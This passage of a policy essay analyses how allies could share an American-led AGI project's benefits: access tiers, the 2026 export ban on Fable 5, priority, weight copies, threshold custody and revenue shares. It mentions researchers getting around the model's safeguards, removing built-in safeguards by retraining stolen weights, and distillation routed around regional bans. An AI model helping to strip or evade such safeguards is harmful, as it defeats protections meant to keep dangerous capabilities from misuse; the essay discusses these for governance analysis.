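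An AGI project would weaken the scheme further, because the scheme relies on a private company that stands between the ally and the US government and loses money when the government intervenes. If the United States itself led the project, the government granting access could also withdraw it, and there might be nobody with a contract to lobby on the ally's behalf. The ally would still have the data centre. Alternatively, it could join other middle powers in building a model, which Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. In a summary of the interview, Reed adds that Leicht expects this cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

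### The rungs of the ladder

"Access to the model" can mean several things, and by the end of 2026 American companies were offering most of them.

| Rung | What the user can do | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Claude Fable 5, for everyone, in the second half of June |
| Restricted public version | Use the model through an app, with limits on use | Fable 5 in subscription plans, for up to half of the weekly allowance |
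| Full public version | Send the model any number of requests through an API, with the standard safeguards | Fable 5 on Anthropic's developer platform |
| Safeguards lifted for vetted users | Use abilities that the public version blocks | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Use before release | Test or use the model before anyone can buy it | US agencies, for up to 30 days |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These safeguards are mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to its less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

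A host could therefore move an ally to a lower access tier without changing the model named in the treaty, just by adjusting the classifiers for that ally's users. Some of the ally's quota would then go to answers from an older model. A treaty that guaranteed "the same model" would need to add "with the same safeguards".

The fourth rung has steps of its own. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security professionals, in force since October:

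- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- *Red Team Access* is for organisations that attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. It allows up to 75 users.
- *Specialized Access* is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

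At the upper two levels, applicants must run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls, among other measures. Government teams can also apply. OpenAI expanded its comparable programme, Daybreak, to two tiers in August, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). According to an OpenAI help page, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests from users in the highest tier. Only those users can access GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and they need separate approval to do so.

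### A threshold and an amount

A tier is a threshold that an ally either meets or doesn't, so it can't express a 5% share. Allies also compete little for membership, because approving Japan doesn't take a place from Canada, although both will then want chips. Tiers are therefore a poor way to measure shares, but they do determine how much a share is worth.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme for vetted users, shows how valuable an access tier can be even with few tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and set a later price of $125 per million output tokens (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). At that price, the credits would buy at most 800 billion tokens, which the ally in the worked example, with 25 million tokens a second, would generate in about nine hours. Yet within two months, the partners had found more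 than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity.

Access to a tier can give the ally very little, though, if no quantity is attached. If the host allows the ally only 25 users on the top rung, as Anthropic does, each of them would have to supervise 10,000 agents for the ally to use its whole quota of 250,000 there. Price can also limit how much the ally gets. If it took its $10 billion a year in money and bought output at $125 per million tokens, it would get 80 trillion tokens a year, about a tenth of its quota of 788 trillion.

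An agreement would have to state both the amount and the tier of access, for example "25 million tokens a second, from any version that the host's own companies may use, with the same safeguards and a limit on users no lower than theirs". Government use would need a separate clause, because the host's agencies will usually have a higher tier of access than its companies.

### Who had access between April and July 2026

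Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts, and Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Leicht describes officials in allied capitals reading the list of partners and finding only American companies.

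OpenAI took a similar approach a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the allies told early were the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership formed in the 1940s that includes the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI also demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber specialists in Washington. An informal queue therefore already existed, based on an existing alliance.

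On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and for most of them an attack could harm more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not take allies' financial contributions to American AI into account.

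On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

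The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested the same requests on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. The company complied with the order but disputed the reason for it.

The legal basis was new, and it is bad for any ally relying on an inference quota. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, points out that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export that required a licence. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. If the new reading holds, the department can license or refuse every token that an ally receives from a data centre in Virginia.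 If an ally had lent engineers to a project, the controls on staff would also have locked them out of the model they were working on. An American customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court.

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Delegates there held discussions, mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One of Reuters' diplomatic sources said the partners could be countries or companies. The choice would matter a great deal to an ally, because its government can decide which of its hospitals and banks get the model if the country is the trusted partner, but Washington decides for each company if the partners are companies.

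The first exemption went to companies. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's foreign staff were also exempt. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners received it first. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from partners abroad.

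The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working out with the government when other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5.

In his interview on 19 June, while these events were still unfolding, Leicht argued that the ban on Fable 5 did not breach parity because Americans had lost the model too. Later events fit the distinction he drew. The public model returned for everyone on the same day, so a contract for parity with the US market would have held, although for more than two weeks it would have guaranteed no access. American organisations got access to the vetted model first.

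The European Union was among those waiting. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that in early July a European Commission spokesman said the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, a week earlier, but joining had evidently not given them priority. Axios also noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it saw fit.

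### A framework that few people have read

Companies chose the early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber in consultation with the government. By July, the partner lists of both Glasswing and Daybreak required government approval, according to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

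The formal basis is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directed federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on many issues, argues that licensing resulted anyway, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order. OpenAI's experience supports that reading. The company delayed GPT-5.6 "voluntarily" and launched it broadly only after the administration approved it, which Axios reported on 8 July.

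The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September large companies had read it and most open-source developers had not. It was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent judgements, but the secrecy is not in dispute.

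An ally can't negotiate for equal treatment under rules it hasn't seen, or check afterwards whether it was treated equally. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. In an AGI project, members could at least insist on reading the criteria for each tier before they paid.

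### Dividing a head start

Tiers determine which version of a model an ally can use, and priority determines when. In the likely order that Leicht sketches, American security agencies get a new model first, then trusted defenders, who are mostly American companies, then firms that have passed strict checks. Everyone else gets it some months later, through apps with limited uses, and can use it freely only once the next model has entered the same queue.

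Priority fails the test of proportion because only one party can be first. A party given half of a 30-day head start is still second to a rival with the full 30 days. How much that matters depends on how long a lead lasts, but there are still ways to divide priority.

Members could rotate who receives each new version first. With four major versions a year, an ally with a 5% share would go first once every five years, and might get only a minor update when its turn came. The host's own security agencies would typically have to go second for some versions even if the host had a large share, and for nineteen versions in twenty if its share were also 5%. No American government is likely to agree to that for cyber or military abilities.

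Access could also be ranked by sector, so that a country is first in one field and waits in others. Classifiers make this technically possible, since software that can block requests about hacking could also open a model early for, say, drug design. Enforcement would be hard because a general model is useful for nearly everything, so the host would have to monitor what early users did with it. Priority by sector works best where an ally has something the host needs. Leicht observes that AI companies have promised to cure diseases, and that somebody must test the cures and build plants to make them. An ally with good hospitals for clinical trials could reasonably ask to receive the first drug candidates, and the project would gain by agreeing.

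Under **simultaneous release**, everyone gets the model on the same day, as with Fable 5 on 1 July, so no one has a head start. If the model is dangerous, however, attackers get it that day too. Members could reduce this risk by making the release simultaneous only among themselves, with all of their security agencies sharing the 30 days before public release that American agencies now have. More people would then know about the model before the public did, so Washington would want each agency to meet its security standards first.

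A limit on delay would be easier to negotiate than a rank in the queue. Members could agree, for example, that no ally receives a version more than 14 days after the first American company does. Both sides can check this by counting days, and the limit can be shorter for members that contribute more. The agreement would need to define when the count starts, so that the host can't postpone it by calling early use "testing".

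Getting access second is sometimes good enough, because priority matters less for software that everyone shares, as long as whoever finds a flaw reports it. In April, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers repaired it. Every country that runs OpenBSD benefited, including those with no access to the model. But if only one country uses a piece of software, such as its tax system, nobody else will look for the flaws in it. The first user might also keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it, which Leicht thinks the US National Security Agency (NSA) would be tempted to do.

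### Who heard first about the weak cryptography

The clearest case of priority so far involved a discovery made with unreleased models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing such models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and were withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

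On 2 December, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the United States and confirmed that it was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The public learned on 5 December, after both governments, that a problem existed but not where it was.

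The companies had good reason to limit who was told, since each additional person who knows the method might leak it. But the limit was a choice, unlike a shortage of chips, and telling Japan would have taken nothing away from Britain except some secrecy. The order in which governments are told could matter a lot. A government that knows which algorithms are weak can protect its most exposed systems first, while one that knows only that some are weak has to replace everything or guess. In principle, a government that also has the method could read messages that others still think are safe.

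No tier or quota would have helped an ally here. An ally would still have had parity with the American market, since American companies outside the small circle had no more information than European ones. Even an ally with early access to every released model would have learned of this from someone else, because the models were unreleased. An agreement on AGI would need a separate duty to tell members about dangerous findings within a set time, and a list of the officials in each country who may receive them.

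### The vaccine dispute of 2021

Governments have already gone to court over who was owed a scarce product first. In August 2020 the European Commission, acting for the EU's member states, agreed to buy 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company. Britain had its own contract. In January 2021, AstraZeneca told the EU that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned in the first quarter because of low yields at a European plant. Deliveries to Britain from British plants continued.

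The Commission published a redacted version of its contract with AstraZeneca that month. The contract required the company to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver the doses on an approximate schedule. The clause on manufacturing sites treated the United Kingdom as part of the EU, so the Commission concluded that the British plants should supply the EU as well. AstraZeneca argued that it had promised effort, not a fixed number of doses, and that it owed the output of the British plants to Britain first.

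The EU also used its control over territory. At the end of January it began to require authorisation for exports of vaccines made in the EU, and in March Italy used the new rule to stop about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from leaving Italy for Australia, even though Australia had a contract too.

In April the Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels, where a judge ruled on interim measures on 18 June. Both sides claimed to have won. The Commission stressed that the judge had found a serious breach of contract, because AstraZeneca had not used its British plants for the EU, and had ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each one missing. AstraZeneca put the total due by September at 80.2 million doses, including those delivered before the case, and compared this with the 300 million the Commission had asked for. The company had already supplied more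 than 70 million. It also said the court had found that the Commission had no exclusivity or right of priority over other customers.

These accounts are compatible. The EU had a right to serious effort at every plant named in the contract, but no right to be first, because the contract contained no such term. The ruling also came five months after the shortage began. Late doses were still useful because people still needed vaccinating, but a ruling that late on an ally's early access to an AI model might concern a version the host had already replaced.

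The parties settled in September 2021. AstraZeneca committed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses in three instalments by the end of March 2022, with capped price reductions for late delivery. The settlement left open who should have received doses first.

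## A copy of the model: holding the weights outright or in parts

The EU had to sue over its vaccine doses because AstraZeneca decided where they went. A government with a copy of an AI model's weights, and its own chips to run them, would not need to sue, because it could keep using the model whatever the host decided. People who worry mainly about being cut off therefore tend to think a copy is the only entitlement that matters.

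The best evidence for holding the weights is from June 2026. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) recounts that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on 2 June and lost it ten days later. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises states to keep any weights they have lawfully obtained, and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on continued supply. This advice mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone may download. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. An ally in an AGI project would want the weights of the project's own model and the capacity to run them.

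### What 50,000 chips could do with a copy

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion learned numbers. At one byte per number, the file is 2.8 terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second could transfer it in under four minutes. Giving a copy to one ally, such as Japan, would not reduce what another, such as Canada, could receive.

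An ally with only 5% of the weights can't run the model. Since every ally needs a full copy, a project could set a minimum contribution for receiving one, then give the members above that minimum different numbers of chips depending on how much they contributed.

In the worked example, the ally's inference quota used only 25,000 of its 50,000 chips. With its own copy, the ally could use all 50,000 to serve the model and run 500,000 agents, twice as many as under the quota. Or it could keep 25,000 chips serving the model and use the rest to train it further on the ally's own language, laws and medical records. The host couldn't log the ally's requests, block them or raise the default reasoning effort.

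The chips would have to be on the ally's own soil. If they were in Virginia, the host could shut them down, and the ally could not run the weights on its drive in Tokyo. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and 130 to 180 megawatts, so half as many chips would cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion and draw 65 to 90 megawatts. A rich country can afford this, but few have done it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined AI clusters of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s in October 2025.

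The copy also becomes outdated. If the host stopped sending new versions, the ally would have to improve the model itself, with 50,000 chips against the 500,000 the project uses for training. A training run that takes the project three months would take the ally two and a half years. Better methods would reduce the computing the ally needs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that such methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, in the same three months, an ally with a tenth of the chips could train a model about as good as the one the project trained 27 months earlier. But its engineers would have to know the new methods, and the weights don't include an explanation of how they were trained.

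This is still much better than having no model. Last year's model may be good enough for sorting security alerts, reviewing code or deciding which flaws to repair first. But Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something newer. An ally that wants more than a floor needs a clause entitling it to every new version. The host could stop honouring that clause at any time, and the ally would then have only the versions it had already received.

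A copy also lets the holder examine the model. A customer sees only the model's answers, but a government with the weights can have its own researchers look for hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to favour the host. The government can't undo the choices made in training, though. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think that safety depends on those choices, and that middle-sized countries should build a model together to have a say in them.

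### Why a host would refuse

Washington can cut off an ally's hours on American chips if the ally sells them to a sanctioned company, but it can only protest if the ally passes on the weights. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, partly because the software kept spreading. A copy also outlasts the government that received it, so the host has to consider who might win the ally's next three elections.

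In January 2025, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, with preferential treatment for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal authority behind it remained. The Commerce Department used that authority against Anthropic a year later.

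The risk of theft is probably the host's strongest objection. Suppose each site holding the file has an independent 2% chance of losing it to a thief in any given year. With nine sites, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 17%. In practice the sites would not be equally secure, and a competent spy agency would start with the weakest.

Nobody knows how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, found no confirmed public case up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since thieves and victims both have little reason to disclose a theft. According to the report, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

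Protection against a major state is much harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data makes the weights slow to steal even if every other defence fails. Staff work in pairs, and shielding stops the equipment from leaking radio signals. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

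An ally could build such an enclave, and its government might vet staff more thoroughly than a private company can. The host could then deliver the file on an encrypted drive, as the draft proposes for large transfers. This would be easier in one respect than serving the ally from abroad, because a large remote quota is hard to combine with a strict limit on outgoing data. A quota of 25 million tokens a second is about 100 megabytes of text a second, and a channel with that capacity could carry Kimi K3's whole file out in under eight hours.

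Safeguards are the remaining problem. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities* that many safeguards are part of the weights, and that anyone with the file can remove them by training the model on relatively few examples, with no loss of ability. A clever prompt may get one forbidden answer out of a hosted model, but retraining produces a permanently unrestricted version that the holder can pass on. The host may trust Japan not to do this, but someone who steals the file from Japan could.

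More copies also make any future agreement to limit AI harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that monitoring the use of a model works only if it covers every running instance, and therefore favours keeping the weights in a few known buildings. A host could still accept a few allied sites if they were known and monitored. But inspectors would then watch how the ally used the model, and the ally wanted a copy partly to avoid being watched.

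### Distillation: how a quota leaks

Even if the host never hands over the weights, another developer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and trains a weaker model to produce similar text. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

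The ally in the worked example could use its quota to generate 15 trillion tokens a week, as many as some of the largest known training datasets contain. If it spent one week's quota on questions chosen to produce training data, it could use the answers to train a fallback model on its own chips, which it could keep using after a cut-off.

Washington and Beijing dispute how much a distilled copy is worth. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers,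 and sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional bans. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly reduced the time and money they needed.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither was on sale before August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days. If the agencies are right, distillation can add something useful very late in a model's development, which should worry any host that serves its newest model to others.

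China's foreign and commerce ministries both rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called them groundless, but it also argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That argument reads more like a defence of the practice than a denial of it. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, add that the commerce ministry threatened to respond if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

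Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) supports the claim that the practice is widespread. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Reuters also says this could weaken American limits on chip sales to China. This evidence doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

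For an ally, the American countermeasures may matter more than the dispute. The three agencies advise companies to look for very high volumes of requests and for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. An ally switching on 250,000 agents would match that description. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so an ally could unknowingly receive worse answers than it paid for. The agreement could forbid secret alterations in exchange for the ally's promise not to distil, and auditors could check both. It could also let each ally distil one fallback model, to run only if the host cuts off access. This would reduce the host's lead, but much less than handing over a full copy would.

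### A key in nine parts

The members could also take a middle option and share a copy that none of them can open alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and distributing parts of them among the founding members. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project has built AGI.

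Forethought bases its design on Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first international communications satellites. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, an online discussion, notes that Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, whereas an AGI project might give its founders only encrypted pieces of the weights.

*My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the same Forethought note under another title, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. It is easiest to follow with three countries, two of which must cooperate. Encryption locks the file with a key, which is just a large number. Suppose the key is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a second number at random, say 3, and draws the line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 with every step:

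- Japan gets the height after one step: 7 + 3 = 10
- Germany gets the height after two steps: 7 + 6 = 13
- Canada gets the height after three steps: 7 + 9 = 16

Japan and Germany can compare their numbers, see that the line rises by 3 per step, and go back one step from 10 to find the key, 7. Japan and Canada see a rise of 6 over two steps and get the same answer. Japan alone can't work out the key, because a line of any slope could pass through its 10, and each slope gives a different key. Real systems use keys of up to 78 digits, and their arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, which ensures that a single part reveals nothing about the key.

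A higher threshold requires a more complicated curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of the fifth degree. The members would probably divide only the key, because dividing the file itself by this method would make every part as large as the whole file. Each member could then store a complete encrypted copy of the model, and none could deprive the others of the model by destroying its own copy.

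Forethought's nine founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Unlocking the file takes two thirds of them, or six, so any four can block it by refusing to take part. If four lost their parts, nobody could open the file again. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 do not include the United States, so six allies could open the file against its wishes.

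That conflicts with Forethought's voting rule. Releasing the weights is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, so the allies could not approve a release without it. But they could still unlock the weights by combining their six parts. An American negotiator might therefore ask for a different division, with four of twelve parts for the United States, one for each ally, and nine needed to unlock them.

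| Who combines their parts | Nine equal parts, six needed | United States holds four of twelve, nine needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States and five allies | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| United States and four allies | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Six allies | Unlocks | Stays locked |
| All eight allies | Unlocks | Stays locked |

The second arrangement gives the United States a veto and still prevents it from acting alone. But it takes away much of what an ally wanted from a copy, since the allies could no longer use the model if the United States cut them off. With equal parts, they could still use it if they had enough chips outside the United States.

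Divided custody protects well against theft while the file is locked. If each part has the same 2% yearly risk of being stolen, the chance of a thief getting six of the nine in one year is about one in 200 million. The real risk is higher, because several members might use the same faulty software or the same dishonest contractor.

### The model has to be readable to run

A chip can't ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights, so to use the model, the founders have to combine their parts and decrypt it in a data centre. Whoever controls that data centre may be able to copy the model, and a state that has a copy no longer needs the other founders' parts to run it. An AGI model would presumably run continuously, so its weights would be decrypted nearly all the time.

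The problem starts before the weights are encrypted, because they change constantly during training and are readable on the project's machines throughout. Somebody then has to encrypt the finished file and delete the original. If an American company does this in an American data centre, Germany has no easy way to know that no readable copy remains. It could send inspectors, but a file that fits on a portable drive is easy to hide.

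Threshold custody on its own is therefore a poor defence against a host that intends to defect. It is better suited to models that nobody is running. The founders could lock away a version they consider too dangerous to use, or keep a reserve copy for the allies to open if the host cut them off. For the reserve to be useful, the host would have to deposit every new version, and the allies would have to check that the encrypted file was the current model. They could unlock it for a test, but they would need to run the test somewhere where none of them could copy the model.

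### How far secure hardware helps

Some AI chips already offer a partial solution called confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, where the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read them. The chip first sends the members a signed statement of which software it is running. They check the signature and send their parts of the key only if the software is the version they agreed on. The chip then decrypts the model internally and outputs only its answers.

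If this worked perfectly, it would solve most of the problem, because a state could own the building and still be unable to take the model. Today's chips fall short. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the manufacturers' security models exclude physical attacks, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when a bank rents machines from a cloud company, but much less so when a treaty has to restrain a government with its own laboratories and unlimited time alone with the hardware.

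The signature is also a weakness. Gekker and colleagues note that in systems of this kind, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default. For most AI chips that vendor is NVIDIA, so an ally would be relying on a company under American jurisdiction to certify that the American government had not tampered with the chips.

Gekker and colleagues propose a sturdier device, the secure weight module, which would hold the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and no command for reading the weights out, and it would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against major states will take 18 months to four years to develop, or until between early 2028 and mid-2030, counting from July 2026. The complete module is probably several years away. Some of the authors work for companies that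 sell AI security, so they have an interest in the demand for it, but they don't present the device as close.

Such a module would help the host more than the allies. A module in Osaka would let Japan run the model but not copy it or train away its safeguards, which would address two of the host's objections. It would do little about the data centre where the project trains the next version, because the module only runs finished models. Distillation would also remain possible, because the module has to output the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues list distillation as an open problem.

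The host would still want a way to recall the model, perhaps by having each module stop unless it receives a new authorisation every month. If the host alone issued the authorisations, Japan would have little more than an inference quota served from a building in Japan. The founders could issue them jointly, using the same six-of-nine rule as for the key. The United States could then not switch off Japan's copy by itself, but if Japan misused the model, any four founders could stop it by withholding their parts. This seems the most promising use of divided custody, because the parts would be needed every month and not just on the day of unlocking.

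*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways of tying a model to hardware. One uses tiny physical differences between chips as fingerprints, so that the weights run correctly only on one particular chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip. Taalas makes chips of this second kind, which generate about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times the rate of ordinary AI chips.

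A project could give an ally chips with the model built in. The model's file can be copied without limit, but the project could make only a limited number of these chips, so 5% of them would give the ally a real share of the work the model can do. The ally could keep the chips in its own country and run them without asking anyone, but it would be stuck with that version of the model until the next delivery. A state with good enough microscopes might still be able to read the weights from the silicon.

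## A share of the money: licensing revenue, profit and equity

An ally that takes its share as money doesn't need a guarded building, AI engineers or security checks that satisfy the US government. The project sells its model's work and sends the ally its share of the revenue. The ally receives no secrets about the model, so none can be stolen from it. Money can also be divided to the cent, and half the money buys about half as much.

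The ally can spend the money on whatever it lacks, including things unrelated to AI. One likely use is support for people whose jobs AGI takes over. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) expects governments to provide most of this support. They will be short of money for it because they rely partly on taxes on wages. If a German insurer replaces 1,000 clerks with an American model, Germany loses the clerks' income tax just as they apply for benefits, and the insurer's payments for the model go abroad. If a million people in the ally's country lost their jobs this way, 5% of sales in the worked example would provide $10,000 a year for each of them, and 5% of profit would provide $1,000.

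### Sales or profit

The project in the example sells $200 billion of work a year, spends $180 billion and keeps $20 billion as profit. An ally with 5% of sales would collect $10 billion, or half the profit. A second ally on the same terms would take the other half, and a third would push the project into a loss. Shares of sales can't add up to 100%, as shares of profit can, because sales also have to cover costs such as chips and electricity. A claim to 5% of sales is therefore far bigger than a claim to 5% of the project, and few hosts would grant it.

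The host could offer 0.5% of sales instead of 5% of profit. Either would pay the ally $1 billion at the start, but a share of sales would usually be safer for the ally, because profit can disappear even while sales grow rapidly. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, yet it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term supply. A programme that matches employees' donations to charity added another $2 billion in costs.

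Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, which excludes pay in shares and the charitable charges. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that it was $2.5 billion. An ally with a 5% share of that quarter would have received very different sums depending on whether the share was of revenue, profit or adjusted profit.

| Base | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 5% of it |
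|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $850 million |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.5 billion | $125 million |
| Operating result | loss of $567 million | nothing |
| Net result | loss of $23.3 billion | nothing |

The net loss came mostly from an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and the notes' rise in value counts as a cost to the company. If a treaty promised "5% of profit" without defining profit, the host could base its payment on any of the last three rows.

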